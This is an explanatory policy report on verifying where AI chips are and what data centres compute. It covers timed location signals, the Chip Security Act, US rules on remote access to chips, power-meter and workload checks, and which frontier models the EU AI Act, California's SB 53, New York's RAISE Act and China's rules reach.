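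The result is only as trustworthy as the chip's key and the servers that measure the delay. If someone extracted the key, another machine near the server could respond in the chip's place. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, Nvidia's location feature measures delays to servers that Nvidia runs. The result would be auditable in the sense used here only if outsiders could test those measurements as well as receive them from Nvidia.

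### What the location leaves out

A chip can't respond if it is in storage, broken, switched off or disconnected from the internet, so an inspector who gets no reply knows only that something needs explaining. A regulator could require each chip to check in every month and treat a long gap as grounds for a visit. It would have to tolerate innocent failures, because a large data centre will always have some chips out of service.

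When a chip responds to a location check, the response identifies the chip and puts an upper limit on its distance from the server that sent the request. Like a chip inventory, the check doesn't show who is using the chip or for what. This is partly an advantage, because the check can work without exposing the customer's data.

If officials found a chip in the wrong country, they could investigate the buyer or stop further sales, but the chip would keep working.

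### Signals, inspections and sworn statements

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that timed signals and physical inspections were the two best ways to verify a chip's location. Its cost-benefit analysis favoured signals, backed up by a small number of inspections. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* similarly describes inspections as effective but so labour-intensive that they are better suited to high-risk exports than to routine use. The table also includes video inspections, which IAPS considers too, and sworn statements.

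| Method | What it establishes | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed signals | A chip that replied is within a certain distance | Low once servers are in place | No answer from chips that are off or disconnected |
| Physical inspection | The chip was at the site that day | High | Infrequent, and requires access |
| Video inspection | The camera showed a chip | Lower than a visit | The operator can stage or fake the pictures |
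| Sworn statement | A person has made a claim and can be punished for lying | Very low | Relies on honesty until someone checks |

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. If 5% of a site's chips are missing and an inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random from the sales records, there is a 95% chance that at least one belongs to a missing chip. Larger losses are easier to find. In the Megaspeed case, about 50,000 of 136,000 chips (37%) were allegedly missing. If that were true, ten random serial numbers would have had a 99% chance of including a missing chip. These odds hold only if inspectors can reach all the declared sites and see the chips they ask for.

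This makes CSET's combination sensible. Signals can cover thousands of chips every day and direct inspectors to places where chips have stopped signalling without explanation. Inspectors can then find out whether those chips are in storage or gone. A sworn statement adds little evidence by itself, but makes it easier to punish a company whose chips turn out to be missing.

### The Chip Security Act

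Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster are among the sponsors in the House. The bill would require makers of controlled AI chips to verify the chips' location after export and report signs of diversion or tampering. As introduced, it gave companies 180 days after enactment to comply with the location requirement. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* notes that the Commerce Department would also have to study further security measures.

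Companies could choose how to comply. The bill might allow on-site inspections, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, and Infobae also lists sworn statements as an option. This flexibility would make the law easier to comply with, but the law's value would depend heavily on which method the Commerce Department accepted. If a statement from the buyer were enough, the Act would cover many exported chips but make few of them auditable.

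The bill wouldn't require a remote off-switch. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, claims that the bill forbids off-switches, but the passage it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring them. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. That would move from tracking chips to controlling them, and would revive the objections to off-switches discussed earlier.

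As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but had not passed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it, and the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final defence package, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act seems likely to become law. The final text is expected to require location tracking or inventory monitoring.

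The same package includes two other bills. According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, though Lau and colleagues describe an updated version with a permanent ban. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China by companies in allied countries. Separately, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act and sent it to the House. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the act would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected because of their information. This could help in the cases that signals miss, since an employee may know why a rack of chips isn't sending any.

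The Chip Security Act would cover a minority of the world's compute even if everyone complied, because a tracking duty on exports would apply mainly to the roughly 18% that has gone to countries other than the United States and China. A government that wanted to track AI compute in general, and not just keep it from a rival, would need a separate rule for domestic chips.

### Is the technology really untested?

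The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, describing the requirements as new, untested and potentially unworkable. In a July 2025 letter, it and other industry groups had asked for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress imposed any requirements.

Foster gives a different account of Nvidia's position. He told MIT Technology Review that in private technical discussions, the company's representatives had responded to the anti-smuggling requirements with something like "yes, of course we can do it", but had never put this in writing. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account, and Foster, as a sponsor of the bill, has an interest in showing that it is practical.

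Nvidia's products suggest that chips can be tracked to some extent after they are sold. In December 2025, the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that it confirmed could identify which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026, shortly before chief executive Jensen Huang was due to testify to Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and will support audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

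The claim that chips can't report their location is therefore no longer convincing. But the system hasn't been tested on a large scale against people who want to defeat it. Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence for customers who wanted to monitor their own equipment, and 100,000 chips is less than 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that an imperfect check would still be worthwhile because it could warn officials early and raise the risk for smugglers. That seems right, as long as officials don't treat a clean report as proof that no chips are missing.

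The industry's concern about trust is harder to address with a demonstration. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia over possible hidden access to its chips, and customers elsewhere may dislike equipment that reports to an American company or the US government. If they switched to Huawei, the United States could no longer track their compute. For now, Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia widely, so the United States has some room to insist on tracking.

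### Renting controlled chips from abroad

A chip in Malaysia can pass every location check while a company in Beijing uses it over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access a path of least resistance for companies that can't import the hardware.

Until recently, the law on renting out chips' computing power was unclear. The 2023 rule prohibited exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but didn't expressly mention such rentals. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips they weren't allowed to buy.

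Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. A blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper bound is close to half of all AI compute and is best read as a sign of how little is known. But even the lower bound is slightly above Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, so better chip tracking could leave the larger of these two sources of Chinese compute unaffected.

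BIS addressed rental in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company from China or another listed country access to more than 12 million TPP. The operator of a foreign data centre also needs a licence if it later starts renting its existing chips to such a company. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

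Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, these chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fortieth of the 10^26 FLOP in the revoked executive order. The threshold is low enough to include training runs far below the frontier. It applies to one data centre or to several that share work, so a customer renting a few chips at each of many unconnected sites might stay below it at every site. Spreading chips out this way would make a single large training run difficult but would be less of a problem for running finished models.

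Compliance depends on the data centres knowing their customers. Suppliers must ask whether any customers come from the listed countries, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. The rule therefore creates much of the know-your-customer duty that Heim and colleagues proposed, but only to identify certain foreign users. It doesn't require American or Malaysian customers to disclose what they are training for their own use.

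Its legal basis is open to challenge. BIS now claims that the 2023 rule prohibited these rentals all along, a position that The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with some derision. WilmerHale points out that BIS had previously asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority. The House has passed that bill, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), but it isn't one of the three in the final defence package. The AI Overwatch Act's provisions on remote access could settle part of the question. Data centres that were already serving the restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future chip exports.

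## Whether outsiders can find a data centre and check what it computes

The new American rule on renting out controlled chips works only if someone knows where the chips are and what the data centre's customers do with them. It is possible to know one without the other. A grid operator may know exactly where a data centre is and how much electricity it uses, but not whether it trains AI models or simulates the weather. A cloud provider's accounts may reveal a huge training job to an official who doesn't know where the data centre is.

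### How large a training site has to be

The number of chips in a training run depends on its total computation and how long the developer is willing to wait:

chips = training FLOP ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × seconds of training)

An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. Completing a run of 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked executive order, in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) would therefore take about 32,000 H100s. At 1.4 kW each, including their share of the other equipment, they would draw 45 megawatts. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts over the same period.

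These figures depend on the hardware and the schedule. The larger run would need only 26 megawatts at Stargate Abilene's computing power per megawatt, but 67 megawatts at that of Huawei's Horinger site. A developer willing to wait a year could complete the same run with about 8,000 H100s and 11 megawatts.

| | 10^26 FLOP in 90 days (45 MW) | 10^25 FLOP in 90 days (4.5 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid records | A very large customer, usually with its own high-voltage connection | One of many industrial or commercial customers |
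| Permits | Usually a planning file for a data centre, and often permits for backup generators | Perhaps only an application to refit an existing building |
| Satellite images | A large building with rows of cooling equipment, and often a substation | Little to distinguish it from a warehouse or office block |

A data centre that draws 45 megawatts uses about as much power as 37,000 average American homes. The grid operator has to plan for that load, often years ahead, so the host government can learn about the site before it opens. A foreign government can't demand the grid operator's records, but it can buy satellite images and estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. In an April 2026 paper reviewing 20 hardware mechanisms, Ansari adds that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat.

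At 4.5 megawatts, the evidence is much weaker. The chips would fit in about 400 servers, which could occupy one hall of a building with other tenants. The utility would still have a meter there, but an official checking its records would find many factories, hospitals and ordinary data centres that use similar amounts of power. Smaller training runs are even harder to find. According to Ansari, BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, roughly what a supermarket might use.

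The sites on Epoch AI's public map average 157 megawatts of computing equipment, more than three times the 45-megawatt example. The map concentrates on the largest sites, so a 45-megawatt site could be missing from it without being hidden. But nobody has shown that public evidence alone can produce a complete list of sites that size, let alone of sites a tenth as large.

### What data centres already have to disclose

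A disclosure duty can reveal smaller sites without outsiders having to search for them. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive and a supplementary 2024 regulation require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database every year. That much power can run about 360 H100s, which would need more than two years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP at the speed assumed above. Any single European site that could do it in 90 days would therefore exceed the threshold and should appear in the database, unless an exemption applies.

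The database wasn't built to monitor AI, however. Operators report things like floor area, installed power, electricity and water use, reuse of waste heat, server capacity and data traffic. The 2024 rules don't require them to report how many AI chips a site has, who uses them or whether anyone is training a model. The rules also exempt sites that serve only defence or civil protection, and the public sees totals rather than the figures for each data centre. The database gives European officials a good starting point for a register, but it would need at least a chip count to show how much AI compute is in Europe.

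Malaysia may soon require data centres to disclose both their power use and their imports of GPUs, the type of processor that Nvidia sells for AI. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that they would have to do so, The Vanguard USA reports. The two figures would be more useful together, because officials could compare them. If a site declared 10,000 H100s, those chips should draw about 14 megawatts when fully busy. A reading of 25 megawatts would give officials a reason to ask what else was in the building, though it might be ordinary servers.

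Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters above a threshold equivalent to about 100,000 H100s linked at over 100 gigabits a second. A cluster that size would draw about 140 megawatts, three times as much as the site in the example. A company could therefore have done a reportable training run in a cluster that was too small to report. It would still have had to report the run, but officials would have had no separate record of the cluster to check that report against.

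Ansari reviews the EU's threshold, the American order and Britain's voluntary model testing, and finds that all three rely on compute figures supplied by the companies. None of the three jurisdictions has an independent technical way to check those figures.

### How an outsider could check the workload

Ansari rates the readiness of each of the 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. The top rating, "currently deployable", means a working prototype or commercial system exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research, those that "require R&D" have no working prototype, and the last category is "speculative". The five below most directly concern what a data centre is computing.

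| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Currently deployable | Which customer used how many chips, and for how long | Chips that companies own and use themselves |
| Workload classification | Currently deployable with cooperative operators, near-term with uncooperative ones | Whether a job looks like AI training | What the model can do |
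| Know-your-customer checks | Near-term | Who the customer is and what it says it is doing | Whether the stated purpose is true |
| Power metering | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | How much electricity the site is using | What kind of computing it is doing |
| On-chip counting | Requires R&D | How many operations a chip has performed | What they were for |

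Billing records are the easiest starting point because cloud providers already keep them. They show the type of chip, the hours used, the power drawn and the traffic between machines. The 10^26 FLOP run in the example would use about 69 million H100-hours. Under a proposal by Egan and Heim that Ansari describes, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours, without needing to look at the customer's code, and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. With a warning at half the threshold, a regulator would hear about this run after roughly 35 million chip-hours, or 45 days.

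The approach works best for developers that rent their compute, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because no outside provider bills Google, Meta or SpaceXAI for most of theirs.

Billing records may not show whether a job is training a model or running one. Software can estimate this from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. In research that Ansari cites, such software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

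A classifier that is right 95% of the time could still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags, because most jobs are of no interest to a regulator. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs that the law covers. A classifier with 95% accuracy on both kinds of job would flag 95 of the 100, along with 495 of the others, so fewer than one flag in six would be correct. The provider could avoid most of these false flags by looking first at chip-hours, since very few jobs use tens of millions of them and staff could review those individually.

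The 95% figure also comes from cooperative conditions. In April 2026, Ansari found no systematic test of these classifiers against operators trying to mislead them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites more recent work in which classifiers lost accuracy on disguised workloads. A regulator could reasonably use a classifier to identify honest companies that have forgotten to file a report, but shouldn't treat its output as proof in a dispute with a hostile one.

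Some rules depend on more than a job's size and type. A law might forbid certain training data or require a particular safety test, and providers can't check compliance without seeing the customer's files. A possible solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that can run a program and sign a statement about it without revealing the contents. Nvidia's H100 has one. But according to Ansari, the available versions don't yet work across many chips at once, while a frontier training run uses thousands. For now they are better suited to confirming a small test on a single chip than to verifying a whole training run.

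### Counting operations on the chip

A counter built into each chip would measure computation more directly than a bill or an electricity meter. H100 chips already contain counters that engineers use to find faults and improve performance. Adapting these would be the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined opponent because the owner can access the counters through the chip's control software.

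Two other designs would be harder to defeat. One would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. The other would route everything entering or leaving the AI chip through a separate monitoring processor in a tamper-proof case. This processor would be easier to protect physically, but no published study establishes how much it would slow the chip down. Ansari suggests adapting the existing counters for domestic rules, where operators mostly cooperate, and developing the sealed processor for international agreements.

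Neither of the stronger designs is close to use. By the estimate given earlier, developing and rolling them out would take five and a half to eight years from when a major chipmaker begins serious work. Even then, each counter would report the total for only one chip, so a regulator would still have to work out which of 32,000 chips had been used for the same model and add up their totals.

### What an electricity meter can rule out

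Inspectors can already attach an electricity meter to a data centre, and they don't need to trust the chips inside to do so. Every operation uses energy, so a meter seems to offer a simple way to check how much computing took place. Kimpson and colleagues tested this idea in the hard case, where an operator declares some work and may secretly be doing more.

The main difficulty is that the energy needed for an operation varies with the kind of arithmetic and the state of the machine, so one meter reading is consistent with many different amounts of computation. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the most undeclared work that a reading could fail to rule out, as a fraction of the machine's capacity for the declared type of work. Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, they got an upper bound of 1.16.

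In the worst case, an inspector couldn't rule out undeclared work larger than all the declared work the machine could have done in the same period. This is possible because a chip performs some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. The bound is deliberately cautious, since it combines worst-case assumptions that may not all hold at once. But in a trial on a real chip, undeclared work equal to 0.41 of capacity passed the energy test.

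The bound falls if inspectors know more, although part of the improvement comes from what they are willing to assume:

| What inspectors have | Upper bound on undeclared work |
|---|---|
| A trusted meter, and confirmation that the declared work ran in the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also a rerun of the declared work on their own machines, with the original chip's operating conditions known | 0.34 |
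| Also an assumption that undeclared work resembles one of two measured AI workloads | 0.071 |
| Also an assumption about the power the chip uses for things other than computing | 0.059 |

The rerun depends on knowing how fast the original chip's clock was running, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of checking this is ready to use. Without such a method, the bound stays at about 1. The last two steps give inspectors no new access. A treaty body that quoted 0.059 as the accuracy of its meters would therefore be assuming much of that accuracy rather than measuring it.

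Even 0.059 could matter at a large site. The 32,000 H100s in the example could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. If the same fraction applied to them, it would amount to about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, more than the EU's threshold for a whole model. This is only an illustration, because the measurements come from an older chip and Kimpson and colleagues don't offer a bound for an entire data centre. They also used the chip's internal energy counter. A meter on the building's power supply would include cooling and conversion losses, which would loosen the bound.

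Meters are still useful for simpler questions, such as whether a supposedly closed data centre is drawing 40 megawatts or whether a site uses far more power than its declared chips could need. Ansari notes that scientific and financial computing can also use a lot of power for long periods, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. A high reading is best treated as a reason to inspect the site.

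### American know-your-customer rules

A cloud provider that checks its customers can learn things that no meter can measure. Ansari describes checks on who ultimately owns the customer, who its key staff are and what it plans to do with the compute. These checks are technically straightforward for one provider, but coordinating them across providers is harder because a customer that one company turns away can go to another.

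The United States doesn't appear to have a general duty of this kind. The revoked executive order called for identity checks only on foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend them to domestic customers using compute at frontier scale. The closest replacement is the November 2026 export rule on remote access.

The National Law Review reports that, under the rule, BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when the direct customer is an intermediary that trains or provides models for a Chinese company.

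The trigger is about 750 H100s, which draw roughly one megawatt. Analysts would be unlikely to identify an AI site that small from satellite images. Customer records can therefore reveal much smaller users than a search for buildings can, if the records are accurate.

The rule places binding requirements on some rented compute and creates documents that an auditor could examine, but only for customers tied to China and other listed countries.

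The rule's future is also uncertain, because its legal basis is in doubt and because it is an interim rule, on which BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the legal question. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

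Passing the bill wouldn't necessarily close the gap. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly and recommends expanding the definition. The bill would only give BIS the power to regulate remote access, so officials would still have to write a rule requiring providers to identify their customers.

### Training across several sites

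The site calculations so far assume that a developer trains a model in one place. If the developer can divide the work among several data centres, a rule that applies only to sites above a certain size may not cover the training run. Ten sites of 4.5 megawatts could together supply the computing power of the 45-megawatt site, though slower communication between them would probably waste some of it.

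Krys and colleagues, whose research Ansari summarises, describe training methods that need much less communication between machines. Start-ups have used them to train the 10-billion-parameter models mentioned earlier, an important demonstration on a small scale. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter per token, or small piece of text. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP in the example. Krys and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can keep up with the frontier.

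A regulator can fairly easily oversee a large company that connects several of its own giant campuses, because each campus is visible and the regulator can require one report for all of them. Training spread across many small sites with different owners is harder to oversee because no single provider sees the whole job and no single operator can stop it. Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps improving, outsiders' ability to detect frontier runs physically could weaken within a decade. The sceptic Milton Mueller argues that governing AI compute would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic.

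Mueller's conclusion seems too strong for frontier training, at least for now. A run spread over ten sites still needs about 32,000 chips, which someone has to buy or rent. Sales records and customer accounts could therefore reveal a run that no map of large buildings would show. The EU's 500-kilowatt reporting threshold is also low enough to include each site.

The practical answer is to add up compute by customer instead of by building. The new American rule does some of this by counting capacity across linked data centres. The method fails when the sites belong to companies that don't share information, or when one of the sites is in a country that won't cooperate.

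### When the computing happens after training

Inference also makes a focus on large training sites less effective. Ansari explains in a September 2026 paper that a model can become more capable after training if it spends longer on each problem, tries many answers or uses software tools. The EU threshold and the revoked American one count only training compute. In Ansari's example, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that does much more work on each question.

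On the assumptions used here, training the second model in 90 days would take about 320 H100s and 450 kilowatts of power. That power draw is just below the level at which a European data centre has to report its energy use. The numbers in Ansari's example are illustrative, and the saving would surely differ from task to task. Still, a regulator who looked only for 45-megawatt training runs would miss this model.

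Whoever uses the model still has to supply the computing later. A company that offers such a model to millions of people needs large data centres, which officials can find in the usual ways. A small group that wants answers to a few difficult questions might need very little computing. Finding large sites therefore remains a reasonable way to identify the biggest providers, but a poor way to find everyone with access to a dangerous capability.

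It may also become harder to tell training from inference. Classifiers can currently do it because the two put different patterns of load on the chips. But developers now do a lot of training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, so much of a training run consists of running the model. Ansari expects classifiers to become less reliable as the two kinds of work become more alike.

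Oversight of inference would have to rely more on the companies that run the models. A training customer may sign one contract for thousands of chips over several months, whereas a model provider receives huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs. Providers can check who is behind each account, but reading the requests intrudes much more on users' privacy than measuring the size of a training job.

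Ansari found that providers already use the technology for 15 of 20 inference mechanisms, but the ratings behind this finding are largely one person's judgement. A second reviewer checked seven of the 20, agreed on five and rated the other two slightly more pessimistically.

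## Which models and which development work current laws reach

Several jurisdictions now have laws that can apply to large AI models, but different events trigger them. A company takes on duties under the EU's AI Act when it puts a model on the European market, under California's law when it trains a large enough model, and under China's rules when it offers a service to the public. A developer that keeps a powerful model to itself may therefore have duties in California but none in China.

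### The EU's AI Act

The Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. That definition is vague, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough numerical test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn written prompts into images or video.

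Narrow models don't qualify even if they pass that size. The guidelines exclude models trained with 10^24 FLOP if they can only play chess, only transcribe speech or only model the weather. By the same reasoning, a specialised biology model probably falls outside these rules, although Sastry and colleagues warned that specialised models could be dangerous.

Every provider has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also document the model and inform companies that build on it, but the Act exempts free and open-source models from these two duties under certain conditions. Models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models, don't qualify for this exemption. Their providers must also test them for weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from intruders.

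The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A provider can contest this by showing that its model isn't among the most advanced, but the European Commission won't accept good safeguards as grounds. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that choice.

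A company that offers an advanced model to Europeans has the same duties wherever it is based. Foreign companies, such as American or Chinese ones, must also appoint a representative in the EU.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. Officials can therefore learn about a model before it is trained. But the estimate may be off by up to 30%. A company that honestly predicts 8 × 10^24 FLOP might use 1.04 × 10^25, although it is supposed to keep checking during training.

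Everything the provider does to a model after the start of its main training run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. This avoids most of the disputes that Ball and Ramakrishnan worried about over what counts as a new model. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers their whole lifecycle, so a developer could apparently keep improving an early 2025 model and still use the later deadline.

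A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the model's original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so another company would have to use almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it before becoming a provider. A company that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would not count as one, although that much compute would be enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties for a model trained from scratch.

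The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and models developed solely for scientific research. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed many of the Act's duties but left those on general-purpose models unchanged (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successes). These "frontier developers" must publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents.

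Developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

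New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the same 10^26 and $500 million tests. Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

China has no compute threshold. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. The measures expressly exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A Chinese company could therefore train a model of any size and use it only internally without triggering these duties.

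Military work is also largely outside the American and Chinese rules. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and China's rules apply to services offered to the public, which military systems are not. American university laboratories mostly fall outside the rules because few could afford 10^26 operations. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also exempted accredited colleges and universities doing academic research.

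### Leading developers and the EU code of practice

Providers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote for the EU in 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign (UGGC Avocats, *AI Act*, 2025), and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list.

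The table combines that list with Epoch AI's training estimates from mid-2025. The column for California's test allows for likely growth since then. "Unknown" means the estimates are not enough to determine the answer.

| Developer | Models above 10^25 FLOP, mid-2025 | Largest estimate, FLOP | Above California's 10^26 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Very likely by now | Signed in full |
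| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Very likely by now | Signed in full |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes, by estimate | Signed in full |
| Mistral AI | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Unknown | Signed in full |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes, by estimate | Safety chapter only |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 | Likely by now | Not signed |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Unknown | Not signed |
| Zhipu AI | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Unknown | Not signed |
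| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Unknown | Not signed |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Unknown | Not signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | None listed | – | Unknown | Not signed |

The EU's systemic-risk duties apply to a model above 10^25 FLOP only if its developer puts it on the European market. New York uses the same test for models as California. China's filing duty depends on the service, so it applies to the public chatbots of the Chinese developers in the table, and to the other developers only if they offer a service to the public in mainland China.

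The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much the code covers. Only four of the 21 signatories had a model on Epoch AI's list of 33, but those four developed 21 of the models (64%). Adding xAI's two models brings the safety chapter's coverage to 70% of the list.

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of 25 models on the list. Full signatories account for 43% of those models' combined compute and xAI for 39%, nearly all of it from Grok-3. The full signatories' true share would be higher, because the eight models without an estimate all come from OpenAI and Google. Still, xAI's decision to sign one chapter affected more compute than the decisions of the 17 signatories with no model on the list.

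The law still applies to Meta and the Chinese developers that refused to sign. They have to prove compliance in some other way, and the Commission has said it will check non-signatories more strictly, according to UGGC Avocats. Signing gives less protection than lawyers sometimes suggest. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), only official European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission hasn't yet requested any for general-purpose models.

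The Commission's enquiries extend well beyond the signatories. In late August 2026 it asked more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, about their safety and security measures, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report. Epoch AI's list contains models from 12 developers, so many of the companies the Commission questioned probably have models that are smaller or newer than those listed. The Commission hasn't named the companies, and an enquiry doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

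### How many models pass the thresholds

Epoch AI found the 33 models by checking releases from leading laboratories, benchmark leaderboards and the most downloaded large models. It calculated training compute directly where developers had published enough detail. For many other models, it estimated compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tried on models with known compute. It couldn't confidently rule out another 22 models, so the mid-2025 total could be as high as 55.

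Epoch AI's page still showed the old count of 33 in late November 2026, and no newer count seems to have replaced it. The true number is almost certainly higher, because developers have released many large models since that count was made.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 (both 90% confidence intervals). They also expect each year to add more models than the one before.

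Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 projection ranges from about 10 in the low scenario to about 80 in the high one. "Notable" models are ones that set records, attract many citations or matter in some other way, so the number of models a law covers could be larger. Epoch AI counts a base model and its later versions as one model, much as the EU does.

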